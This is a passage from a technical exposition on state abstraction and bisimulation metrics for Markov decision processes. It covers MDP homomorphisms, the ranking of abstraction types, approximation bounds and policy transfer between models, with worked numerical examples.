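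A policy lifted from such a reduction gives all pairs in an orbit the same probability. Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, build neural networks that satisfy this constraint whatever their weights are, though the designer has to supply the symmetry. One of their tasks is balancing a pole on a cart, where the push needed when the pole falls left is the mirror image of the push needed when it falls right. They report that their networks learned faster than unconstrained ones on this task, a grid world and the video game Pong.

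Some reductions don't come from any symmetry. In the four-state machine with reliable repairs, "new" and "good" are bisimilar, but no automorphism exchanges them, because running a new machine leads to two states with probability 1/2 each, while running a good one leads to three.

*On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes* (Narayanamurthy and Ravindran, 2008) proves that finding the symmetries of an MDP is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, up to polynomial factors. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for graph isomorphism. By contrast, partition refinement finds a smallest homomorphic image with a polynomial number of operations on blocks. For each action in a state, it records an entry containing the reward and the probability of entering each current block. It keeps two states together if they have the same set of entries, whatever the actions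 are called.

This test refers only to blocks, whereas a test for symmetry refers to the unknown symmetry itself. With k actions, each state can have k! possible renamings, so Narayanamurthy and Ravindran store sets of renamings in a compact form. Their reduction is useful in practice because programs for graph isomorphism are fast on average and can find the symmetries of an MDP.

### The lax bisimulation metric

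Exact homomorphisms are as fragile as exact bisimulations. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*, therefore adapt the bisimulation metric to them, beginning with a relation. An equivalence relation E is a lax bisimulation if, whenever it pairs s with t, every action a in s has a partner b in t such that

- R(s, a) = R(t, b), and
- P(C | s, a) = P(C | t, b) for every equivalence class C of E,

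and every action in t has such a partner in s. Ordinary bisimulation is the special case in which b must be a.

Taylor and colleagues prove that a lax bisimulation pairs two states exactly when some homomorphism merges them. Suppose f(s) = f(t). Because g_t is onto, for each action a of s there is an action b of t with g_t(b) = g_s(a), and the homomorphism equations give both actions the same reward and the same probability of entering each class. Conversely, a lax bisimulation gives a reduced model with one state for each class and one action for each distinct behaviour available there. States in the reduced model may then have different numbers of actions, which Ravindran and Barto's definition allows and the theorem requires. For example, suppose one state offers two equivalent ways to repair and one way to run, and another offers one way to repair and two equivalent ways to run. If every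 state of the reduced model had to have three actions, no homomorphism could merge these two.

The metric first compares state-action pairs:

δ((s, a), (t, b)) = |R(s, a) − R(t, b)| + γ K_d(P(· | s, a), P(· | t, b)).

To compare two states, we match each action of either state with the closest action of the other and take the largest of the resulting distances:

d(s, t) = max{ max_a min_b δ((s, a), (t, b)), max_b min_a δ((s, a), (t, b)) }.

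This is the Hausdorff distance between two sets of actions. As with the ordinary metric, d is a fixed point. (Taylor and colleagues use weights that keep all distances at or below 1.) The solution, d_lax, is zero exactly for lax bisimilar states, so the pairs at distance zero are those that a homomorphism can merge. It also satisfies

|V∗(s) − V∗(t)| ≤ d_lax(s, t) ≤ d_bis(s, t),

where d_bis is the ordinary bisimulation metric. The second inequality holds because the action with the same name is always one of the possible matches.

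The states H and T are at distance 1 under the ordinary metric and 0 under the lax one. The lax metric still keeps some irrelevant differences, though. The two states in which quitting costs 0 or 100 are still at distance 100, because the action that costs 100 has no close match in the other state.

The lax metric also takes more work to compute. With k actions, each pair of states requires k² transport problems in each round instead of k. In the earlier example with 1,000 states and 4 actions, the number per round rises from about 2 million to about 8 million.

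To merge states within a tolerance ε, we can group them around seed states as with the ordinary metric, but we must also match each member's actions with the seed's so that no matched pair is further apart than the states are. The merged model averages the rewards and probabilities of matched actions. In the scaling used here, Taylor and colleagues' theorem implies that the optimal values of a block and any of its members differ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), the same bound as before. The value of any policy of the merged model differs from the value of its lifted version by at most the same amount. Together, these bounds imply that the lifted version of the merged model's optimal policy loses at most 4ε/(1 − γ) compared with an optimal policy of the original model.

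They tested the metric on a cross-shaped world with 25 states: a centre and four arms of six cells each. The centre gives a reward of 1, and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. They chose the seed states at random and ran the procedure with both metrics for values of ε between 0 and 1. Because the error bounds differ by a factor of 2, they gave the lax metric half the tolerance.

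With the lax metric, the number of blocks fell quickly and levelled off at about 6 or 7. The natural reduction has 7 states, one for the centre and one for each distance from it. The ordinary metric tends to merge neighbouring cells first, although these can behave quite differently. The experiment shows how much the lax metric compresses a world chosen for its symmetry. It did not measure how much reward the lifted policies earned.

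### Approximate homomorphisms

The metric can require too much computation, and a designer may already have a plausible reduction in mind. In *Approximate Homomorphisms*, Ravindran and Barto keep the maps f and g_s but no longer require the equations to hold exactly. The reward and transition probabilities of each reduced state-action pair are weighted averages over all the original pairs that map to it. The weights can be equal, or they can reflect how often an agent encounters each original pair while learning.

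One example is a navigation task whose four quadrants are mirror images except for some obstacles. The reduced model has a single quadrant, in which moves into two regions succeed only with probability 1/2 and 3/4 because the obstacles differ between the original quadrants.

By this definition there is an approximate homomorphism between almost any two MDPs, so its usefulness depends on the size of the error. Let K_r be the largest difference between an original reward and its average in the reduced model. For each original state-action pair, add up the differences between its probabilities of entering the blocks and the averaged probabilities, and let K_p be the largest such sum. Let D be the difference between the largest and smallest rewards in the reduced model. The lifted version of an optimal reduced policy then loses at most

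(2/(1 − γ)) · (K_r + (γ/(1 − γ)) · D · K_p/2).

This bound can be very loose. Suppose that in the 5 × 5 grid a move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and a move north with probability 0.8 (Ravindran and Barto's figures), and that a failed move leaves the agent where it is. With equal weights, both moves succeed with probability 0.85 in the reduced grid. Then K_r = 0, K_p = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 and D = 1, so the bound for γ = 0.9 is 20 · 9 · 0.05 = 9. No state has a value above 10, so a loss of 9 would be nearly all of the value.

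The actual loss is zero. All shortest routes from a cell use the same number of moves east and the same number north, and their order doesn't affect the expected discounted reward. Any policy that keeps to shortest routes, including the lifted policy, is therefore optimal. The reduced model's values are still slightly wrong, since it gives 4.78 for both (1, 3) and (3, 1), whose true values are 4.84 and 4.71. Ravindran and Barto explain that such errors can be harmless because an optimal policy depends only on how the actions rank, so an error that leaves the best action ranked first doesn't change the policy.

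Taylor and colleagues show that their metric can tighten this kind of bound. The bound's probability term then reflects how much the next states differ in behaviour, instead of treating any two of them as maximally different. Replacing the Kantorovich distance with total variation gives the older bound.

### Continuous states and actions

A robot moving on an open floor towards a goal has infinitely many states and actions, and any rotation about the goal is a symmetry. Here f can map each position to its distance from the goal, which reduces a plane to a line, while g_s describes each move relative to the direction of the goal. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues replace the sum in the transition equation with

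P′(B | f(s), g_s(a)) = P(f⁻¹(B) | s, a)

for every measurable set B of reduced states, where f⁻¹(B) is the set of states that f sends into B. Optimal values still agree, and the proof changes variables in an integral where the finite proof groups a sum.

Lifting is harder, because infinitely many actions can share a new name and we can't divide a probability equally among them. Nor can we give each set of actions the probability that π′ gives to its image, because two actions that share a name π′ always chooses would then each have probability 1. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues avoided the problem by considering only deterministic policies, which need just one suitable action in each state. Their learning method also requires each g_s to be one to one, so it can rename actions but not merge them.

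Panangaden, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions*, removed both restrictions. They require only that π↑ give the actions whose new names are in B the same total probability that π′ gives B. Using theorems from functional analysis, they prove that such a policy exists whenever the action spaces are locally compact metric spaces, which includes the usual sets of forces or velocities. They also prove that every lifted policy has the same value as the reduced one. The existence proof doesn't show how to calculate the policy, so they designed a separate procedure to do so. Their learning algorithm trains neural networks for f and g_s with a loss based on the lax metric, and learns the policy at the same time.

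### Preserving values with fewer states

The homomorphism equations are sufficient for preserving values but not necessary. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker condition. Each abstract state u stands for a probability distribution ν(· | u) over the original states, and its value is the average value of the original states under that distribution. Such a model can reproduce these averages for every policy of the original MDP if every next-state distribution P(· | s, a) is a linear combination of the distributions ν(· | u).

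Suppose every action in a large MDP leads to one of two distributions, k₁ and k₂, or to an equal mixture of them. Two abstract states are enough, one for k₁ and one for k₂. An MDP homomorphism may need separate states for the mixture, because it requires transition probabilities to match exactly. The value of an original state is its immediate reward plus γ times the corresponding mixture of the two abstract values.

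Using the abstract states reduces the computation needed to evaluate a policy. With |S| original and |U| abstract states, the main computation for one evaluation grows as |U||S|² + |U|³ instead of |S|³. For 1,000 original states and 10 abstract ones, this is about 10 million steps instead of a billion, ignoring constant factors. But the agent still has to choose an action in each of the 1,000 states, so the decision problem is no smaller.

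Zhao and colleagues also claim that a policy with optimal abstract values is optimal in the original MDP. This requires the further condition that every original state has positive weight in some abstract state. For example, if no transition leads back to the starting state, its weight can be zero in every abstract state, and the agent's choice there then has no effect on the abstract values. When the linear condition fails, Zhao and colleagues bound the error in a policy's performance and optimise a guaranteed lower bound on that performance.

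### Going back from the reduced model

The map f cannot be inverted, because it sends both (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (3, 1) in the reduced grid. The reduced grid therefore cannot represent a reward for visiting only (1, 3) or a policy that avoids the cells above the diagonal. Adding either to the problem would require splitting the merged cells again.

Two models may also each contain detail that the other lacks. The colleague's model distinguishes left wear from right wear, while another model could have only one worn state but distinguish new machines from good ones. Both map onto the engineer's two-state model, but neither maps onto the other.

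Lifting values to the original MDP requires only f, but lifting a policy also requires the action renaming g_s for every state. For example, one optimal policy in the reduced model moves north below the diagonal and east on it. An agent at (1, 3) that uses f but not g_s looks up the action for (3, 1) and moves north to (1, 4), which corresponds to (4, 1). It then moves north to (1, 5), which corresponds to (5, 1), and keeps moving north into the wall. It earns nothing, although the reduced model correctly gives its starting cell a value of 5.31. With the renaming, it would have moved east from (1, 3) and reached the goal in six moves.

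## State abstractions ranked by what they preserve

An agent that only needs to act well can often merge more states than a bisimulation or an MDP homomorphism allows. A state abstraction is any function φ from the states of a ground MDP to a smaller set of abstract states. It merges s and t when φ(s) = φ(t), and the states merged into one abstract state form a block. In *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006), Li, Walsh and Littman sorted abstractions into five types by what merged states must have in common.

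Let Qπ(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π. Each type of abstraction is named after the quantity that is unaffected by differences between the states it merges.

| Type | What merged states s and t must share |
|---|---|
| model-irrelevance | R(s, a) and P(C \| s, a), for every action a and block C |
| Qπ-irrelevance | Qπ(s, a), for every action a and every policy π that treats merged states alike |
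| Q∗-irrelevance | Q∗(s, a), for every action a |
| a∗-irrelevance | the value V∗(s) and one action that is optimal throughout the block |
| π∗-irrelevance | one action that is optimal throughout the block |

Model-irrelevance is the bisimulation condition, so the coarsest abstraction of this type gives the bisimulation quotient.

The second row needs its restriction on policies because bisimulation does not preserve action values for every policy. For example, the policy that repairs only left wear gives the two bisimilar worn states different values. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, however, describes this type as preserving action values for all policies.

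### The ordering

Each type in the table implies the next.

- Model-irrelevance implies Qπ-irrelevance. If π treats merged states alike, the induction used for bisimilar states shows that Vπ is constant on blocks. Merged states therefore agree on R(s, a) + γ Σ_C P(C | s, a) Vπ(C), which is Qπ(s, a).
- Qπ-irrelevance implies Q∗-irrelevance. Policy iteration, a standard algorithm, starts from any policy π, switches each state to an action with the highest Qπ, and repeats until nothing improves. It always ends at an optimal policy. If we start from a policy that treats merged states alike, Qπ is constant on blocks, so the improved policy can also take one action throughout each block. The final policy then treats merged states alike too, and its action values are Q∗.
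- Q∗-irrelevance implies a∗-irrelevance, because states with the same action values have the same best actions and the same maximum.
- a∗-irrelevance implies π∗-irrelevance, which only drops the requirement on values.

None of these implications can be reversed, as the following pairs show. The second and third rows use γ = 0.9, and the last uses γ = 1/2. In the first row there is only one action, and neither s nor t gives an immediate reward.

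| Merged pair | Satisfies | Violates |
|---|---|---|
| s leads to a state worth 2, t to states worth 0 or 4 with equal probability | Qπ | model |
| s leads to a state where quitting is free, t to one where it costs 100; working there pays 1 per step | Q∗ | Qπ |
| the two states where quitting is free or costs 100 | a∗ | Q∗ |
| left-worn and right-worn, when right repairs fail once in 1,000 | π∗ | a∗ |

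In the second row, an optimal agent never quits, so s and t both have value 9. Under a policy that always quits, their values are 0 and −90. In the last row, repair is the best action in both states, but their values are 12 and about 11.993.

### Weights over merged states

To plan with abstract states, we need one reward and one next-state distribution for each block and action. Bisimilar states supply the same numbers, but at the coarser levels merged states may disagree. The usual remedy, as for approximate homomorphisms, is to give each ground state s a weight ω(s), with the weights in each block adding up to 1, and to average:

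- R̄(B, a) = Σ_{s in B} ω(s) R(s, a), and
- P̄(C | B, a) = Σ_{s in B} ω(s) P(C | s, a).

The abstract model depends on the weights, but under a∗-irrelevance its optimal values do not. Let v(B) be the optimal value that the states of B share. Then

R̄(B, a) + γ Σ_C P̄(C | B, a) v(C) = Σ_{s in B} ω(s) Q∗(s, a).

Every Q∗(s, a) on the right is at most v(B), with equality for the shared best action. So v solves the abstract model's Bellman equation whatever the weights are. If an action is optimal in the abstract model, the average equals v(B), so the action must be optimal in every state with positive weight. If all weights are positive, planning in the abstract model therefore gives an optimal policy for the ground MDP. The proof also covers the three finer types, since they imply a∗-irrelevance.

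### Where planning and learning fail

The guarantee fails for π∗-irrelevance. For example, suppose the states rich and poor pay 1 and 0 per step forever, with γ = 0.9. In a start state, the action "left" pays 1 and leads to poor, while "right" pays 0 and leads to rich. Right is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9 and left is worth 1.

In rich and poor, all actions have the same effect, so every action is optimal in both and π∗-irrelevance lets us merge them. The merged state has a value w between 0 and 10 that depends on the weights. In the abstract model, left is worth 1 + 0.9w and right is worth 0.9w, so the planner chooses left for any weights and the agent earns 1 instead of 9.

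Q-learning, which needs no model, makes the same mistake. After action a in state s with reward r and next state s′, it moves its estimate of Q(φ(s), a) a little towards

r + γ max_b Q(φ(s′), b).

If we keep restarting the process, the estimates for left and right both build on the same estimate for the merged state, so left ends up ahead by 1. The abstraction can still express the correct policy, and an algorithm that tries whole policies and compares their actual returns could find it. Walsh and colleagues likewise note that policy search may still work here.

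They state the results for all five types, with proofs in the 2006 paper.

| Type | Planning in the abstract model | Q-learning on abstract states |
|---|---|---|
| model, Qπ, Q∗ | optimal | converges to an optimal policy |
| a∗ | optimal | may not converge, but its greedy policy is optimal |
| π∗ | can be suboptimal | can converge to a suboptimal policy |

Under a∗-irrelevance, the value estimates for inferior actions may keep changing. If the agent merges the two states in which quitting gives rewards of 0 and −100, its estimate for quitting depends on which of them it visited most recently. The estimates converge if the rule for choosing actions during learning stays fixed.

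These results concern finding an optimal policy. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces similar conditions for estimating a given policy's value from data that a different policy collected.

### Abstract states are usually not Markov

Abstract states generally lose the Markov property, so the current state and action no longer determine the probabilities of what comes next. This happened with the machine whose right repairs work only half the time, because the merged state discards the information in its history about which bearing is worn.

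Congeduti and Oliehoek (2022), in *A Cross-Field Review of State Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, note that the process on blocks is Markov in general only when merged states have the same probability of reaching each block, which is the transition half of the bisimulation condition. They interpret the weights as a crude belief about the hidden ground state, one that never changes with experience. A policy based on such a belief can be arbitrarily bad.

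A more cautious method replaces each averaged number with an interval that contains the numbers of all the merged states. A worn machine returns to good with a probability between 1/2 and 1. With γ = 1/2, the policy of running good machines and repairing worn ones gives a worn machine a value between 7.5 and 12. Weighting the merged states equally gives 10, while the ground values are about 11.6 for left wear and 7.7 for right wear. Congeduti and Oliehoek prove that the interval model includes every weighted model, and that all these models reduce to the ordinary quotient when the abstraction is an exact bisimulation.

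An abstraction can lose the Markov property and still preserve an optimal policy, as the proof for a∗-irrelevance shows. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, extend this to environments in which everything may depend on the whole history. They start from a nearly symmetric grid and change one cell so that "up" moves the agent down and "down" moves it up. They adjust the rewards for these two actions to offset the difference in value between the cells the agent now reaches and those it reached before. The changed cell no longer behaves like its mirror image, but its action values are the same as before, so the two can still be merged safely.

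Merging states with similar action values provably gives near-optimal policies, even when the abstract process isn't Markov. Merging states with similar state values doesn't have this guarantee. In the coin-guessing game, H and T both have value 1, but if we merge them without renaming the guesses, either guess wins only half the time.

### Approximate abstractions

Exact equality of action values is rare, so Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, merge states that are only similar. They study four criteria, each with a tolerance ε:

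- the optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action,
- the rewards and the probabilities of reaching each block differ by at most ε,
- the Boltzmann distributions over actions, which make an action's probability proportional to exp(Q∗(s, a)), differ by at most ε, and
- each action's share of the sum of all Q∗ values differs by at most ε.

The last two can merge states whose action values have similar proportions but different sizes. Their bounds also assume that the sums used to normalise the values are close.

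If rewards lie between 0 and 1, merging by similar Q∗ costs at most

2ε/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from errors in the abstract model's values. If e is the largest error, averaging within a block contributes at most ε to it and the error in the next block's value contributes at most γe, so e ≤ ε + γe, which gives e ≤ ε/(1 − γ). The other factor comes from choosing actions using those values. An agent that acts on action values with errors of up to e loses at most 2e at each step, so its total discounted loss is at most 2e/(1 − γ).

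No value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the bound is useless once it reaches that size. For a fixed ε, this happens when γ is close enough to 1.

| γ | Largest possible value | Loss bound for ε = 0.01 | ε that limits the loss to 10% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.0005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.00005 |

Merging states with similar models has the bound (2ε + 2γε(|S| − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where |S| is the number of ground states. With 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,800, which is uninformative because no value exceeds 10. Even-Dar and Mansour use a stricter criterion, which requires the differences summed over all blocks to be at most ε. Their bound is 2 for the same γ and ε, but fewer states may qualify for merging. Checking either criterion doesn't require solving the MDP first, but checking similarity of Q∗ does.

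Experiments by Abel and colleagues suggest that actual losses are much smaller than the bound. They set γ = 0.95, solved each problem, and grouped states with similar Q∗. In a taxi problem, raising ε from 0.02 to 0.025 reduced the number of abstract states with no loss of value. At ε = 0.025 the bound is 20, the largest value possible, so it guaranteed nothing. Above that, performance dropped sharply, perhaps because the agent earns no reward unless it completes every step of the task. In random MDPs with 100 states, where many policies are nearly optimal, value declined gradually. These experiments show how far states can be merged, but not whether merging saves computation, because each problem was solved first.

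### Finding the smallest approximate model

Even-Dar and Mansour show that finding the smallest approximate model is NP-hard by proving that it is NP-complete to decide whether one with at most K states exists.

The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, dividing n points into K groups so that any two points in a group are at most ε apart. Each point becomes a state and each coordinate becomes an action. The reward for action j in state i is the j-th coordinate of point i, and every action leads to a uniformly random state. Since transitions are the same everywhere, two states can differ only in their rewards, so a valid partition of the states is exactly a valid grouping of the points. A fast method for the MDP problem would solve the grouping problem too.

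They also give a polynomial-time approximation. It links states whose rewards are within ε, then repeatedly removes links between states whose probabilities of reaching the connected groups differ by more than ε in total. If two states in a remaining group are at least √|S| links apart, the smallest ε-approximate model must have at least about √|S|/2 states, and the algorithm returns the original MDP. Otherwise it merges each group into one state. The resulting model is no larger than the smallest ε-approximate model, but its tolerance can be as high as √|S| · ε. For 10,000 states, the result may be 200 times larger than the smallest model or have a tolerance of 100ε.

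Restricting the criteria for merging states avoids the difficulty. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* studies transitive criteria, for which the best abstraction can be computed efficiently. One such criterion merges two states when their action values match after rounding to the nearest 0.1, so each state has exactly one possible block. However, it separates values such as 0.149 and 0.151, which are nearly equal.

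### Value-equivalent models and self-prediction

Learned models raise a related question, because a model that predicts every detail of its surroundings may waste effort on details that don't affect decisions. Christopher Grimm and colleagues proposed value equivalence in 2020 as a standard for such models. Its basic operation is the one-step backup of a function v on states,

R(s, a) + γ Σ_u P(u | s, a) v(u).

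An abstract model is value equivalent to the ground MDP for a set of functions if both give the same backup for every function in the set at every state and action. The abstract model can use only functions that are constant on each block. Different choices of the set lead to the three finest levels of the ranking.

| Functions whose backups must agree | Resulting type |
|---|---|
| all functions that are constant on blocks | model-irrelevance |
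| Vπ for every policy π that treats merged states alike | Qπ-irrelevance |
| V∗ alone | Q∗-irrelevance |

For the first row, setting v = 0 shows that the rewards agree, and setting v to 1 on block C and 0 elsewhere shows that the probabilities of entering C agree. The other rows follow because the backup of Vπ is Qπ and the backup of V∗ is Q∗.

A model that only has to match a few functions can be wrong about what happens next. In the earlier example, it could replace equal chances of moving to a state worth 0 or a state worth 4 with a guaranteed move to a state worth 2. Its values would be right, but it would predict a move that never occurs.

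A representation φ is self-predictive if φ(s) and the action determine the probability distribution of the next φ. As the argument about DeepMDP showed, φ is a bisimulation if φ(s) and the action also determine the reward. It is enough for them to determine Q∗ instead, because the reward is then

R(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − γ Σ_C P(C | s, a) V∗(C),

and φ(s) and a determine everything on the right. So an encoder that preserves optimal action values and predicts its own next output exactly reaches the finest level without a separate reward loss.

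This is one possible reason why Luo and colleagues found in 2025 that self-prediction explained much of the gain that earlier work had credited to bisimulation metrics, although their agents only approximate the exact conditions. A network trained to predict a single next vector with squared error learns only the average next vector. If φ is the amount of wear, the network can't distinguish a move to 1 or 3 units with equal probability from a certain move to 2. The two moves have the same value only if value depends linearly on wear over that range.

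### What survives a new reward

Coarser abstractions merge more states because they depend more heavily on the current reward function. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number preserves every abstraction in the ranking, but other changes can break the coarser ones while leaving a bisimulation intact. The transition half of the bisimulation condition doesn't depend on rewards, so a bisimulation remains valid under any new reward function that gives merged states the same reward for each action.

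The coarser levels have no such protection. Suppose we add a bonus of 50 for quitting in the two states that differ only in the cost of quitting. Quitting becomes the best action in one, where it earns 50, but remains a mistake in the other, where it loses 50, so no single action is best in both.

Walsh and colleagues compare the levels in a grid world whose state consists of a position, a colour and a counter. The colour and the counter each have d possible values, so for d = 100 there are 10,000 times as many states as positions. Painting costs more for some colours than for others, advancing the counter always costs 1, and neither helps the agent. The abstraction based on Q∗ drops the counter but keeps the colour, because the colour affects the cost of painting, which leaves 100 times as many states as positions. The abstraction based on a∗ drops both, since an optimal agent never paints.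 The abstraction based on π∗ also drops one of the two position coordinates, and planning with it fails.

If painting at colour 7 began to earn a large bonus, the a∗ abstraction would lack the information needed to collect it. The Q∗ abstraction would still work, because in this example it is also a bisimulation. Both would fail if the bonus were for a particular counter value.

Walsh and colleagues solve several small tasks and keep every variable that matters in at least one of them for use in larger tasks. This spreads the work of computing Q∗ across tasks, but which variables the method keeps depends on the number and choice of small tasks. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* also proposes abstractions with a guarantee for tasks drawn from a given distribution. Such an abstraction can still drop a variable that matters only for rewards that are very unlikely under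 that distribution.

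## Comparing two different Markov decision processes

Someone who has solved one MDP, the source, may want to use its policy in another, the target, with different states and perhaps different actions. To know how far from optimal the policy could be in the target, we need distances between the states of the two MDPs.

### Two models side by side

Two transition systems can be compared by treating them as one system with no transitions between the parts. C. Phillips did this for MDPs in a 2006 technical report, according to *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025). The combined model keeps the states, rewards and transitions of both MDPs, and the ordinary bisimulation metric gives a distance between every pair of states. If repairs are reliable, the engineer's worn state is at distance 0 from both of the colleague's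 worn states.

Tao and colleagues have two objections to this device. The first is that it requires unnecessary computation. Two models with 1,000 states each have 4 million ordered pairs of states between them, but only 1 million pair a source state with a target state. The other pairs aren't needed, because two processes that start in different models stay in different models, so the distances across models depend only on one another.

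The second objection is to bounds based on total variation. Two different models have no states in common, so the total variation distance between their next-state distributions is always 1, even if the models are identical copies. Such bounds therefore can't show how close the models are.

### Copying actions from a small task

Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, used distances of this kind to decide which actions to copy from a small solved task to a large one. In the simplest scheme, we match each target state t to the nearest source state s and take the action that is optimal in s.

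If the metric matches actions by name, copying the source's optimal action once and then acting optimally loses at most 2d(s, t), as in a single model. According to Tao and colleagues, Castro and Precup's theorem also covers only the source's optimal policy and a single step, so it doesn't bound the loss from copying actions at every step.

In experiments, Castro and Precup found that transferring temporally extended actions, which last several steps (such as "walk to the door"), worked better than transferring single moves alone. They also found the metric too pessimistic for choosing actions, and proposed variants that led to better transfer.

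### A distance between models

The generalised metric defines the distances across models directly. The 2025 paper that recounts Phillips's device matches actions by name. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, allow the two models to have different actions. For a state s of the first model M₁ and a state t of the second model M₂, they first compare actions:

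δ((s, a), (t, b)) = |R₁(s, a) − R₂(t, b)| + γ K_d(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | t, b)).

As in the lax bisimulation metric, d(s, t) is then the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of actions, which matches each action with the closest one in the other state. Both models must have the same discount factor. As before, we can find d by starting with zero for every pair and recalculating all the distances repeatedly. The proof by value iteration also still works, with the two models' values in place of a single value function, and gives

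|V₁∗(s) − V₂∗(t)| ≤ d(s, t).

The distance from s to t is the same whichever model we list first. For a state u of a third model M₃, we have d(s, t) ≤ d(s, u) + d(u, t). To prove this triangle inequality, we combine a transport plan from M₁ to M₃ with one from M₃ to M₂. This gives a plan from M₁ to M₂ whose expected distance is at most the sum of theirs. Both properties also follow from placing the three models side by side and using the lax metric.

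The triangle inequality lets us add up errors from different sources. If we learn a model of a real machine from data and then simplify it, the distance between the machine and the simplified model is at most the distance from the machine to the learned model plus the distance from the learned model to the simplified one.

If the models share their states and actions, as a simulator and the real system might, we can compare each state with its counterpart. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R̄. With actions matched by name, the largest distance between counterparts is at most

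(1/(1 − γ)) · max_{s,a} [ |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s, a)| + (γR̄/(1 − γ)) · TV(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s, a)) ],

where TV is total variation. Suppose two copies of the three-state machine differ only in that repairs of the right bearing fail once in a thousand times in one of them. With γ = 1/2 and R̄ = 15, the bound is 0.03, while the largest distance between counterparts is about 0.009.

The generalised metric can also compare a model with its own merged version. If each state is given the rewards and transitions of a representative at most σ away under the ordinary metric, the optimal values change by at most σ/(1 − γ). This is half the earlier bound for blocks that average their members' rewards and transitions, where two members could be 2σ apart.

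Tao and colleagues also calculate how many samples of each action in each state are enough to estimate the distances with error ε. The number grows as |S|²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). For 20 states, γ = 0.9, rewards between 0 and 1, and an error of 1 with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 6 million samples per state-action pair. This is too low, because the derivation applies the confidence level to each estimated probability separately. With 5 actions, the two models have 4,000 probabilities, and the standard correction for making all the estimates accurate at once raises the number to about 19 million.

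### What a transferred policy can lose

Let f match each target state t to a source state f(t), and let g_t translate source actions into actions available in t. The agent in t looks up what the source policy π does in f(t) and takes the translated action. Its regret is the difference between the optimal value and the value it obtains. Tao and colleagues prove that the regret in any target state is at most

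(D + Δ + (1 + γ)e) / (1 − γ),

where

- D is the largest distance between a target state and its match,
- Δ is the largest δ between an action in f(t) and its translation in t, and
- e is the largest regret of π in the source.

To prove the bound, let L be the largest regret in the target. The optimal values of t and f(t) differ by at most D, and π loses at most e in f(t). The remaining gap is between the value of π in f(t) and the value of its transferred version in t. Differences in the immediate rewards and in the optimal values of the next states together contribute at most Δ to this gap. After that step, π may fall short of optimal by up to e in the source, and its transferred version by up to L in the target, which adds at most γe + γL. So L ≤ D + e + Δ + γe + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

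If g_t always chooses the closest action, Δ is at most D, because the Hausdorff matching gives every source action a partner within the distance between the states. The bound becomes

(2D + (1 + γ)e) / (1 − γ),

which is 20D + 19e for γ = 0.9. Choosing the nearest source state for each t makes D as small as possible. A source state that resembles nothing in the target then does no harm, but a target state that resembles nothing in the source makes D large.

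The source regret e has its own large factor because transfer can magnify a policy's mistakes even when D is zero. Suppose the source has two states that lead to each other, and in both a "good" action gives reward 1 and a "bad" one gives reward 0. The policy takes the good action in the first state and the bad one in the second. With γ = 0.9, its largest regret is 5.3. The target has one state that leads to itself, with the same two actions, and is at distance zero from both source states. If f matches it to the second, the agent always takes the bad action and has regret 10.

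The division by 1 − γ is also necessary when the source policy is optimal. In the following models, γ = 0.9 and stopping ends the process.

| Model | State | Stop pays | Go pays | Go leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| source | s | 0.9905 | 0.082 | u |
| source | u | 1.01 | 0.082 | u |
| target | t | 1 | 0.082 | t |

In s it is best to go and then stop in u, which is worth 0.082 + 0.9 · 1.01 = 0.991. State t is at distance 0.0095 from s and 0.01 from u, so its nearest match is s. The agent in t therefore goes, returns to t, and repeats this forever, earning 0.82 instead of 1. Each mistake loses only 0.018, but the agent makes it at every step because f always matches t to s. The regret of 0.18 is close to the bound, 20 · 0.0095 = 0.19.

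### Random models and a wireless network

Tao and colleagues tested the bounds on Garnet MDPs, a standard class of randomly generated models. Theirs had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action could lead to half of the states. They ran 100 trials for each discount factor (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). In each trial, they solved a source model, used its optimal policy in a target model and calculated the regret.

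The regret never exceeded the bound, as the theorem requires. An earlier measure of the distance between MDPs, by Song, Gao, Wang and An (2016), did not bound the regret. Hausdorff matching gave a considerably tighter bound than matching actions by name, particularly for large γ. The new bounds were much tighter than the old ones in separate tests that merged half of the states into representatives or added noise to the transition probabilities.

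In every trial, 2D was larger than the regret even without the division by 1 − γ. Tao and colleagues offer this as an observation that still needs a proof. It can't hold for all MDPs, since in the stop-and-go example 2D is 0.019 and the regret is 0.18. Such failures may be rare in random models of this kind, because every action scatters the agent over many states, so the agent seldom repeats the same mistake at every step.

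The second experiment tested whether the metric can be used to pick a good simulator. An agent had to divide a real wireless network's transmission capacity among a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. Tao and colleagues used data from the network to generate hundreds of candidate simulators, each a learned MDP. They calculated the distance from each simulator to the real network, trained an agent in each simulator, and ran the resulting policies on the real network.

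The researchers estimated the real network's unknown transition probabilities from data and kept only states with enough samples. For the simulator, they started from the same states and added every state reachable from them, because the iteration needs a distance for every possible pair of next states.

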